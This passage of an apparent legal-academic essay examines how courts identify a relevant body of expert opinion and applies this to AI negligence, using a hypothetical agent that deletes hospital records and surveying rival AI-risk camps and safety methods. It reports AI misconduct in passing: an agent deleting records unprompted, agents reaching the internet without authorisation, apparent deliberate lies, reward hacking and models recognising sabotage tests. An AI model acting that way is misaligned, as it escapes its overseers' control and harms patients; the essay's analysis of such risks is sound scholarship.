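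Firearms comparison has divided courts more sharply. An examiner compares the microscopic marks on a bullet or cartridge case with marks from test shots and judges whether the same gun made both. In *United States v. Otero* (2012), a federal court in New Jersey relied on the method's wide acceptance among forensic practitioners, particularly firearms examiners. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a judge of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia also considered the views of scientists outside the trade, some of whom had criticised the method's claimed accuracy. He allowed the examiner to say only that the gun could not be ruled out as the source.

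The wider field in *Tibbs* made sense because the dispute was about how often examiners make mistakes, and a statistician can judge an error-rate study without any experience of firearms. But a court learns very little from a chemist's failure to endorse firearms comparison. A sensible field includes people who know about the disputed point, whether or not they earn a living from the technique.

### Puloka and the purpose of a technique

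*State v. Puloka*, a murder case in Washington state, raised this question about an AI tool. Three people died in a shooting outside a bar in 2021, and the defendant said he had fired in self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a Snapchat video of about ten seconds, which their expert had sharpened with software called Topaz Video AI. Quimbee's *State v. Puloka* explains that the software added many pixels to the picture. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reports that the expert, a videographer, admitted he had no forensic training.

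The defence argued that video producers generally accepted the tool. The prosecution's expert said they were the wrong community. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* summarises his evidence that forensic analysts use methods they can document, repeat and explain, whereas even the developers of a machine-learning tool may not fully understand how it works. The judge agreed in March 2024. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, he held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had neither peer-reviewed the tool nor been able to reproduce its results. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* adds that the software's wide use in cinematography did not persuade him. Bloomberg Law's *Judge's AI Video Rejection Evokes Broader Tech Evidence Issues* reports that he also feared arguments over reliability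 would turn into "a time-consuming trial within a trial".

The judge's choice of field is easy to defend if the relevant field depends on what the technique is used for. A film-maker wants a clear picture and may not mind if software invents some of it, but a jury needs to know what the camera recorded. Even wide approval among film-makers therefore could not show that the tool was suitable for a murder trial.

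However, the choice also favoured one side. The prosecution's expert relied on the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which had cautioned against such tools in forensic work. SWGDE's members include law-enforcement agencies, though its *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025) describes a consensus process that also includes other stakeholders. A defendant may still fairly ask whether a community with close ties to the police should decide which techniques the defence can use. *Puloka* is one trial judge's ruling and does not bind other courts.

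In the running case, the purpose is to decide whether an agent is safe enough to work unsupervised with patient records. Researchers may accept dangerous-capability evaluations as a good way to compare models, but this does not show that they think the evaluations are a sufficient basis for release. The relevant field would include people who test agents before release and people who study whether such tests predict behaviour in use. It might also include engineers who secure medical databases, since they know what can go wrong when software has permission to delete records. C, the AI ethics scholar, would belong if the dispute was about which harms to patients the developer should have looked for, but perhaps not if it was about how to design the test.

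### Cheng's consensus rule

Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, would give the field's opinion a much larger role. In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), he argues that judges and jurors are poorly equipped to answer scientific questions for themselves. If one expert says a drug causes birth defects and another says it does not, a jury has no good way to tell which is right. He proposes that the jury instead ask what the relevant expert community believes, and defer to it.

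Acceptance under *Frye* only gets evidence admitted, but under Cheng's rule the jury would have to decide what the community believes. An expert witness would mainly report on opinion in the field, and a party could not win by finding one brilliant or persuasive dissenter.

In English law, the trial judge decides disputed facts personally under *Penney*, whereas Cheng would have the court adopt the expert community's answer. On the question of reasonable care, *Bolam* protects a respectable minority. If a court extended Cheng's rule to that question and treated surgeons generally as the expert community, the majority's view could prevail over that of the eleven spinal specialists.

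The main objection is that someone must first decide who belongs to the community. In *Puloka*, the judge's choice between film-makers and forensic analysts as the relevant community virtually decided the issue, and the judge could not have used a consensus to make that choice. A supporter of the rule could reply that a judge is better at recognising who works on a subject than at deciding who is right about it. That is plausible when a field has clear limits, as cardiology does, but less convincing when the parties dispute the limits because they know how each group will answer.

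A court could reduce the problem of deciding who counts as an expert by defining the group in more than one way. If the people who run the tests, the academics who study those tests and computer scientists in general all agree, the judge does not need to choose between them. If only the people who run the tests approve of the method, the developer should have to explain why the others lack relevant knowledge.

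### When extra experts add little

Even after a court has decided which field is relevant, counting the experts who hold a view can mislead. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone, since they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. Another expert's agreement adds weight only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, given what the earlier experts have already said.

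Suppose an expert approves of adequate safety tests 80% of the time and of inadequate ones 40% of the time. Her approval is twice as likely if the tests are adequate, so if the judge began with even odds, the odds are now 2 to 1 that they are. Suppose four more experts approve, each as accurate as she is when judging independently. How much their approval changes the odds depends on how they reached their view.

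| How the other four experts decided | Odds that the tests are adequate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each judged independently | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| Each had a 50% chance of copying the first expert, and otherwise judged independently | about 5.5 to 1 | 85% |
| Each copied the first expert | 2 to 1 | 67% |

In the top row, the odds double with each approval. In the middle row, once the first expert had approved, each of the other four would approve of adequate tests 90% of the time and inadequate ones 70% of the time, so each of their approvals multiplies the odds by only about 1.3. In the bottom row, the other four approvals do not change the odds.

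Now suppose that an equally accurate expert, working independently, disapproves. Such experts reject adequate tests 20% of the time and inadequate ones 60% of the time, so her disapproval divides the odds that the test is adequate by three. The probability that it is adequate falls to 40% if the other five opinions come from one original and four copies, but only to about 91% if they come from five independent experts.

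Experts rarely just copy one another's opinions. They may have trained together, read the same papers or relied on the same company's test results, and still have thought about the matter for themselves. Goldman accepts that an expert who follows another's opinion adds some weight to it if she could have spotted a mistake in it. A judge can therefore ask each expert what data she examined and what would have changed her mind.

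His argument matters less under *Bolam*, where the court does not have to decide whether the supporting experts are probably right. It matters more when a jury weighs expert approval as evidence of ordinary care, or when a court measures consensus. It is also a problem for the *Gala* dissent's idea of a school, because the shared teaching that makes a group more coherent also makes its members' agreement less independent.

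### Tests to apply to a body of experts

- Decide which practice the experts need to have accepted, and for what purpose.
- Include in the field people with relevant knowledge of that practice, and see whether a wider or narrower boundary changes the answer.
- Do not reject a small group of real specialists in England. In Pennsylvania, look for a considerable number.
- Prefer a group that includes people who have used the method or something close to it, unless the method is too new for anyone to have done so.
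- Check that the members approve of the method itself and would be willing to rely on it in the same situation.
- Check that they have weighed the relevant risks and that their opinion fits the known facts.
- Find out how far they reached their views independently before giving weight to their number.

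## The main camps in AI risk research and how distinct they are

A court defining the relevant field will hear that AI researchers belong to rival camps, and commentators usually name three. Catastrophic-risk researchers think advanced AI may cause mass harm or escape human control, and work to prevent this. AI-risk optimists think such outcomes are unlikely or can be managed with ordinary engineering and regulation. AI ethics scholars study harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, exploitation and the concentration of power. Each camp might be a school of thought in the legal sense if it is a separate group with its own standards of careful work. But if the camps are loose labels for people who overlap, a lawyer cannot discredit an expert merely by naming her camp.

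### Catastrophic-risk researchers

Members of this camp mainly fear an AI system that is more capable than people and pursues goals its makers did not intend. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the idea to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that such a system could turn out extremely well or catastrophically, so researchers should learn to align it with human interests before anyone builds it. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into five technical problems. Two were negative side effects, where a system does damage while completing its task, and reward hacking, where it earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The other three were supervising systems that people cannot easily check, letting systems explore safely, and keeping them reliable in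 conditions unlike their training.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes the most extreme position. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what a superintelligent one would want. They expect any superintelligence built with present methods to escape control and kill everyone. They want governments to stop attempts to build one anywhere in the world, and they don't think better testing before release would be enough.

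Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, also warns of extinction but would let development continue under certain conditions. In a September 2026 paper, summarised in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, he and at least 20 co-authors warn that AI systems able to do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, with little human oversight. They want companies to accept embedded auditors and report how much of their research AI does. They also suggest safety requirements for continued development, isolated environments for AI research and possibly a limit on how fast capabilities grow. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that meeting such conditions would make it acceptable to continue developing superintelligence.

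The camp relies on theory and, increasingly, on incidents. According to Prospect, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told the *New York Times* that researchers were catching AI systems in what looked like deliberate lies. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that the September paper cites a case in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation. These incidents show that systems can act against their instructions, but the claim that such behaviour could lead to human extinction still depends on argument. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, often written "p(doom)", and that people use "doom" to mean different outcomes.

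Published guesses at the probability of catastrophe vary accordingly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano and almost 100% for Yudkowsky. The numbers come from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, so a court should treat them as rough indications of what each person believes. Even so, they differ enough that a witness who says only that she worries about catastrophe reveals little about how likely she thinks it is. She may also have no objection to a particular product, since even someone certain that superintelligence would be fatal could think an AI office assistant safe to release.

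### AI-risk optimists

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without becoming a separate species that people had to contain. They describe today's AI as "normal technology", predict that it will remain so for the foreseeable future, and recommend treating it that way.

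Their evidence comes largely from the history of earlier technologies. In slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: inventing a method, developing it into products, and the slow process of people adopting those products and adapting to them. A new model can therefore do impressive things in a test long before it changes how a hospital works. He adds that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful.

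Narayanan and Kapoor discuss accidents, misuse and misalignment in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want policymakers to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to failures. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control, because they think those measures would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is more dismissive of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that LeCun considers the probability of catastrophe effectively zero. He has long argued that language models lack the understanding of the world that human-level intelligence needs, and that engineers can build limits into whatever replaces them.

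Narayanan and Kapoor make a weaker claim. They say they are describing the median outcome, and they do not put probabilities on other outcomes. A defence lawyer should be careful about quoting them, because evidence that disaster is not the median outcome does not rebut a claim of negligence. A developer can be negligent for ignoring a danger that is much less likely than not, if the harm would be serious and the precaution cheap.

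Critics challenge the historical comparison. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, disputes six theses it attributes to the essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has firm speed limits, and that people can manage the risks by controlling AI systems without first aligning their goals. A forum post, *AI is not normal technology*, argues more simply that even if the effects arrive gradually at first, that does not show they will stay within the pattern of earlier inventions.

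### AI ethics scholars

Researchers in AI ethics usually start with the people a system affects. In *Gender Shades* (2018), for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They could measure the harm without forecasting because the programs were already on the market.

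Roytburg and Miller explain that a safety researcher often attributes a failure to a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher looks at the institutions and historical inequalities behind the system. Aligning an AI system with "human values" does not reassure someone who wants to know whose values its owner has chosen. Ethics scholars therefore ask developers to involve affected people in design, examine their data for bias, explain automated decisions, and accept outside regulation and clearly assigned responsibility.

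Many of them think the catastrophic-risk camp does active harm. Gebru has criticised effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that influenced much safety research, for promoting a dangerous idea of safety. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of all-powerful machines, whether hopeful or frightening, add to the hype that companies use to sell their products. Roytburg and Miller use the term "distraction argument" for the underlying complaint that money and attention given to speculative disasters can't go towards the harms marginalised people suffer now. Engineers sometimes reply that a demand for justice is hard to turn into an instruction for building a model.

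A researcher from each camp would probably describe the running case differently. A catastrophic-risk researcher would see an agent that deletes records unprompted as a small instance of lost control. Narayanan and Kapoor's readers might see an ordinary failure to restrict a program's permissions. An ethics scholar might ask why the hospital could expose patients to an experimental product without consulting them. All three could still agree that the developer was careless.

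### Two clusters of opinion in Field's survey

Field surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree so widely. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Participants rated their knowledge of technical terms and their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. They then read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and rated the statements again.

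Field identified two worldviews by grouping answers that tended to go together. People with the "controllable tool" view thought that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

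| Average agreement before the reading (1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off badly behaved AI | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

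The safety researchers stand out, but the group is too small and too concentrated in one programme to establish what safety researchers in general believe. They made up about 9% of respondents, and all their averages are exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven people answered these questions. Most had taken part in one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey.

Correlated answers also do not prove that experts divide into two groups. The same correlations would appear if opinion ran smoothly from calm to alarmed, with most people near the middle. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth held both views and so crossed the supposed boundary between the groups. The two views are compatible, since a risk can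 be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

The survey had no category for ethics scholars. One respondent wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", an opinion that fits neither of Field's worldviews.

Field's findings on what respondents knew may be more useful to a judge. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. For scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Safety researchers knew slightly less than others about standard machine learning. An expert on building AI may therefore know little about research on controlling it, and the reverse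 can also be true.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. Among people who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought that we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the worry may have come before the knowledge. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was weak, at 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The reading passages barely changed anyone's mind. A few minutes' reading is much less than knowing the literature well, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the arguments.

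A much larger survey also suggests that the optimist and pessimist labels are crude. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction. A witness who calls herself an optimist may therefore believe in a risk far higher than engineers would accept in a bridge, though the survey answers are almost three years old and AI has changed greatly since.

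### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller looked for the camps in publication records, because people who share opinions do not necessarily work together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then classed each author as working only on safety, only on ethics or on both. Their network contains the 4,564 authors who had at least two of the selected papers.

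The researchers found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. A few well-connected people supplied most of the links between the two sides.

The headline figure of 83.1% makes the division look cleaner than it is. In the network, 51% of authors had published mixed work, 27% only safety work and 22% only ethics work. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed on their own side. Those percentages give exactly 83.1% overall if every collaboration is between two safety researchers, two ethics researchers or one of each, so the calculation seems to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side.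 The two specialised groups seldom write together, but about half of the regular authors belong wholly to neither.

The study measured co-authorship, not citation, so it does not show that the two groups ignore each other's research. Its "safety" group also does not match the catastrophic-risk camp, because the category includes work on making today's models reliable, which an AI-risk optimist could do. A judge could use the study to argue that safety and ethics specialists have partly separate professional communities, but not to predict what any of them thinks about releasing a particular agent.

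### Alliances across the camps

The September 2026 paper has authors from several groups that a simple account of the camps would keep apart. Stan lists Hinton and Bengio alongside OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. All of them wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit their employers, but a lawyer can't assume that a scientist who works for a developer dismisses catastrophic risk. LeCun did not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

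Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that the paper's authors consider an "intelligence explosion" far from inevitable. Shortages of computing power, slow training runs, diminishing returns or research tasks that resist automation could prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that list of obstacles, though they would probably expect them to matter more.

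The recommendations also overlap somewhat. The paper calls for more information about what happens inside AI companies and better preparation for shocks, which resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on reducing uncertainty and building resilience. It also calls for citizens to be able to document and contest harmful uses of AI, a demand an ethics scholar could make. The overlap does not extend to the proposed speed limit. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute defending the normal-technology view, responds to a critic who accepts that AI's economic effects look ordinary so far but still wants governments to restrict what companies release. His position is hard to place in any of the three camps.

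Narayanan and Kapoor overlap with the ethics camp. Before the 2025 essay, they wrote mainly about AI's present and near-term effects, as they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell points out that their case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes and other existing harms. They could oppose a ban on advanced models and still favour strict rules for software that handles patient records.

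Individuals also change their minds. Christiano, who helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, long expected that AI would advance fairly gradually and that developers would make it safe. In September 2026, while announcing that he would join OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). A lawyer who relied on his earlier writings could badly misstate his current opinion.

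Researchers may be divided as much by where they work as by what they believe. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to it and said their managers encouraged them to discuss it. Academics were more likely to expect major obstacles, and one said colleagues who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

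Each side had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had seen sceptics' predictions fail at first hand. Sceptics said companies have reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors, and some interviewees noted that firm believers are more likely to join those companies. The sample is too small and too selective for percentages to mean much. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, recruited some through personal contacts, and left most of the interpretation to one researcher. But the interviews give a court good reason to ask where a witness works and whom she talks to, as well as which camp she belongs to.

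In some disputes, both sides accept the same facts. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* observes that some people see researchers' growing use of AI as the start of a self-improving loop, while others compare it to replacing paper with spreadsheets. More evidence about how often engineers use AI would not settle that argument, because the two sides disagree about where that use will lead.

### Whether the field has a paradigm

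Alignment researchers often explain these disagreements by calling their field preparadigmatic. The word comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement, such as Newton's work on light, that gives scientists a shared model of which problems matter and what counts as solving them. Before Newton, several schools of optics competed, and each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Once a field has a paradigm, its members can take the foundations for granted and work on details.

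Much of AI safety has experts, experiments and good results, but no agreement on its basic problems, methods or standards of success. Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers disagree about what "alignment" means and use almost entirely different empirical standards. Even among people worried about advanced AI, some study the faults of existing models and expect those faults to grow, while others reason from thought experiments about systems nobody has built. Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field cites, calls these the engineering and philosophy approaches.

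Not everyone describes AI risk research this way. Field writes of a substantial body of well-supported theoretical and empirical results, and treats concepts such as instrumental convergence as basic knowledge that many AI experts lack. That sounds more like an established discipline with uninformed outsiders. Engineers who study existing models could also say that they inherited a paradigm from machine learning, in which they train a model, measure it on a shared test and try to improve the score. Their critics would answer that a shared test is not enough if there is no agreement on whether it measures safety.

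After examining Kuhn's many uses of the word "paradigm", the philosopher Margaret Masterman suggested a third possibility in 1970, that a young science may have too many paradigms, each supporting competent work on a narrow part of the subject. AI safety arguably looks like this, because specialists in fairness audits, attacks on models and the supervision of agents each have methods that their colleagues can check, but no common theory connects these areas.

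The difference affects how a court can identify responsible experts. The disagreement over relaxant drugs in *Bolam* cast no doubt on whether psychiatry had competent practitioners. In a field with no common standards, the rival schools may disagree about who is competent, so a judge cannot use the schools' own criteria to decide which of them is responsible. But if Masterman's description fits, the judge can look for agreement within the specialism that deals with the disputed precaution. Deciding whether an office agent should have had permission to delete a hospital's records, for example, does not require a settled theory of superintelligence.

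## Testing the camps against particular safety methods

A developer looking for a responsible body of opinion could point to the three camps. It could argue that if AI-risk optimists approve of how it tested its agent, the objections of catastrophic-risk researchers matter no more than those of some psychiatrists did in *Bolam*. This argument would spare the developer from having to find people who accept its particular tests, and it would protect almost any release that one camp found tolerable.

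### The argument that the camps are schools of thought

The argument has four premises:

- A defendant who follows a practice that a responsible body accepts is not negligent, even if other experts reject the practice.
- AI researchers belong to distinct camps.
- Each camp contains competent and respected people.
- Each camp has its own view of which safety methods are good enough.

If all this is true, a developer whose methods satisfy one camp has not been negligent.

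*Bolam* supports the legal rule, at least for the defendants it covers. The camps clearly contain competent people, since Turing Award winners disagree with one another about catastrophe. There is also recent evidence of separation. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted more than 3,500 papers on AI safety and AI ethics by how seriously each dealt with the other field's concerns, and classed 95.4% as disengaged.

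But people can work apart without disagreeing. Heart surgeons and skin specialists, for example, seldom discuss each other's work, but they aren't rival schools. Only 32 of the papers were written to confront the other field. The argument therefore depends on whether each camp has its own view of which methods are good enough, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Disagreement about harms and probabilities

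The doctors in *Bolam* disagreed about whether to give a drug, whereas the camps often disagree about which harms matter most and how likely they are. A catastrophic-risk researcher and an ethics scholar might run a given test in the same way and disagree only about whether it was worth running.

English law does not leave every question about risk to professional opinion. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to tell a patient about material risks. *Still No(,) More Bolam Please* (2024), an article in the *Modern Law Review*, explains that whether a risk is material depends largely on what a reasonable person in the patient's position would think. *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable*, from Mental Capacity Law and Policy, records that the professional practice test "did not apply to a doctor's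 advisory role". In *McCulloch*, however, the UK Supreme Court did apply that test to the doctor's decision about which treatments were reasonable, so a doctor can rely on her colleagues to defend that decision.

By analogy with *Montgomery*, a developer could not excuse itself by finding experts who think the exposure of medical records is unimportant. The analogy is loose, because *Montgomery* concerns what a doctor tells a patient before the patient makes a choice. A court would have to extend the ruling to cover a company's choice of tests.

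A defender of the camps can reply that schools of medical opinion also disagree about harm. The doctors in *Bolam* were divided over which of two small risks to run. Similarly, a researcher who thinks an agent very unlikely to delete files unprompted may sensibly spend less time looking for that behaviour. This reply holds where a view about risk leads competent people to adopt a distinct practice. But then the practice identifies the school, so an optimist and a pessimist who run the same tests belong to the same one.

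### Critics who do not build models

Many ethics scholars and some catastrophic-risk researchers have never trained a large model. In *Tesauro*, experts who had never used a treatment could not establish a school of thought in its favour. A developer might want to dismiss its own critics for the same reason.

Under the rule, the developer needs a body of supporters, but the hospital group needs only individual qualified witnesses who can explain what went wrong. Testing is also a separate practice, so someone who audits commercial systems may have more relevant experience than an engineer who trains them.

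The objection weakens the developer's own side more. Narayanan and Kapoor are academics who do not run a frontier company. If only builders counted, their approval would not help the developer, and much of the optimist school would consist of people who work for the industry.

### Experts who would condemn every developer

Yudkowsky and Soares think that no present method could make a superintelligent system safe. If a court made that opinion the standard of care for all advanced AI, every frontier developer would be in breach, whether it tested its systems for months or for a few hours.

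Even so, a court should not ignore an expert because she would have advised against proceeding at all. A surgeon who would never have operated on the patient in *De Freitas* could have said so in court, and *The T.J. Hooper* allows a judge to find a whole trade careless. Under *Bolam*, her opinion cannot show that the developer was negligent if another responsible body approves of what it did. Under ordinary reasonable care, she would have to explain why this agent was too dangerous to release and what a careful company would have done instead. If she argues only that nobody should build a superintelligence, she gives the jury little help in deciding whether it was careless to release an office assistant.

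### Releasing a model on the strength of dangerous-capability evaluations

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers choose a harmful task, such as breaking into a practice network, and decide in advance what result would worry them. They usually give the model tools and several attempts so that the test doesn't understate its abilities. If the model does badly, the developer infers that it cannot cause that kind of harm and releases it with ordinary safeguards. If it does well, the developer adds stronger safeguards or delays the release.

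The inference fails if the model can do more in use than it did in the test. It also does not cover harms that nobody tested for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of scientists, describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and real-world behaviour. It rates current assessments of abilities and tendencies as unreliable and reports that some error-prone models scored about as well as more dependable ones.

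*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can vary by about 5 to 20 percentage points with the format of the questions. Companies already test for dangerous capabilities using scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. The paper recommends using them for other safety tests too, because testing a model on its own can give a false picture of how it will behave as an agent. The hospital group should therefore find out whether the developer's staff tested the whole agent or only the model inside it.

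A model might also behave differently if it can recognise a test. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. When asked to tell ordinary test tasks from records of real use, the models did little better than guessing. But two models from the developer Anthropic could distinguish the sabotage tests from real use when prompted. This makes a finding of no sabotage less reassuring, though it does not show that the models changed their behaviour.

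Testing may be improving. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes that developers simulate realistic use, predict how often a model will misbehave, and compare the prediction with what happens after release. An expert could then defend a test by showing that its earlier predictions were accurate. Agents that use tools remain the hardest case, because the simulation may have to reproduce files that change as the agent works, such as those in a hospital's records system.

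Developers have the most obvious reason to defend release on this basis, but people in all three camps have doubts about it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in late 2025, with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within years. They all expect AI systems to keep having faults that evaluations miss, and want independent auditors to test systems during and after training. Ethics scholars have a related complaint. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote Eriksson and colleagues as saying that many benchmarks lack "a clear definition of what they claim to measure".

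Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also examined the 163 papers that did engage with the other field. About three-quarters of the papers from each side discussed what it takes to support a claim about safety. An AI model coded the papers, and nobody checked its coding against independent human judgement, so the figures are rough. Still, both sides appear to be asking when a test result justifies a release, and a researcher's camp does not show how she would answer that question for a particular product.

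### Safety training as the main safeguard

In safety training, people or other models compare a model's answers, and the model is then trained to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. This produces a tendency, so a model trained not to delete files will usually refrain but may occasionally delete them anyway. A permission setting can block deletion altogether.

The evidence suggests that safeguards started out weak but have improved. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that models had become better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, but that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. According to the update, developers have responded with defence in depth, combining safeguards so that one can fail without disaster.

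Those figures concern attackers, and nobody attacked the agent in the running case. They show that training is not a firm barrier, but a court cannot learn from them how often a trained agent will delete records on its own. The developer's own records of the agent's behaviour would be much better evidence of that.

The joint statement in Asterisk is a problem for a developer that relied mainly on safety training. Its signatories agree that nobody has solved the problem of training AI systems to behave as people intend. They say that developers should not treat such training as the last or only line of defence, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would be natural witnesses for an optimist school, agree on these points with researchers who take catastrophe seriously.

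The signatories do disagree about the future. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think better alignment will be essential once AI can do virtually everything people can, because they expect other controls to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor trust those controls more. A court does not need to settle that dispute to decide whether a company should have relied on training to restrain an office agent.

A few signatories cannot speak for everyone in their camps, and the statement does not cover office software. The developer could also say that safety training was its main safeguard but not its only one. It would then have to show what other safeguards it had placed between the agent and the records.

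Ethics scholars have raised a different problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite work by Weidinger and colleagues showing that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups. Safety training could therefore make a model safer by one measure but less fair by another, so an expert who approves of it should be able to say which behaviour it improved.

### Publishing a model's weights

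A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt the model. A hospital could run it on its own machines and keep patient data there, and an outside researcher could examine it without asking permission. But the developer cannot take copies back or monitor how people use them.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company offering a model through its own service can watch for misuse and close accounts, but loses those controls once it publishes the weights. It then has to rely largely on safeguards inside the model, which other people can weaken or remove. Further training can also weaken them by accident, even when its purpose is harmless. Under the framework, developers should therefore assess both the version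 they release and the most dangerous version that others could make from it.

The available protections are not yet very strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update says that open models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year and calls technical methods for managing their risks immature. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the possible safeguards by stage, from choosing the training data to tracing copies after release, and treats them as unsolved problems. Removing hazardous material from the training data looks more durable than teaching a finished model to refuse, but a model that never learned something dangerous can still use the information if someone supplies it later. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls newer protections promising but early-stage.

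None of this proves that publishing weights is careless. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring marginal risk, the extra danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This may be small if a similar model is already freely available. They say most evaluations do not make this comparison properly, so supporters and opponents often argue without the most useful number.

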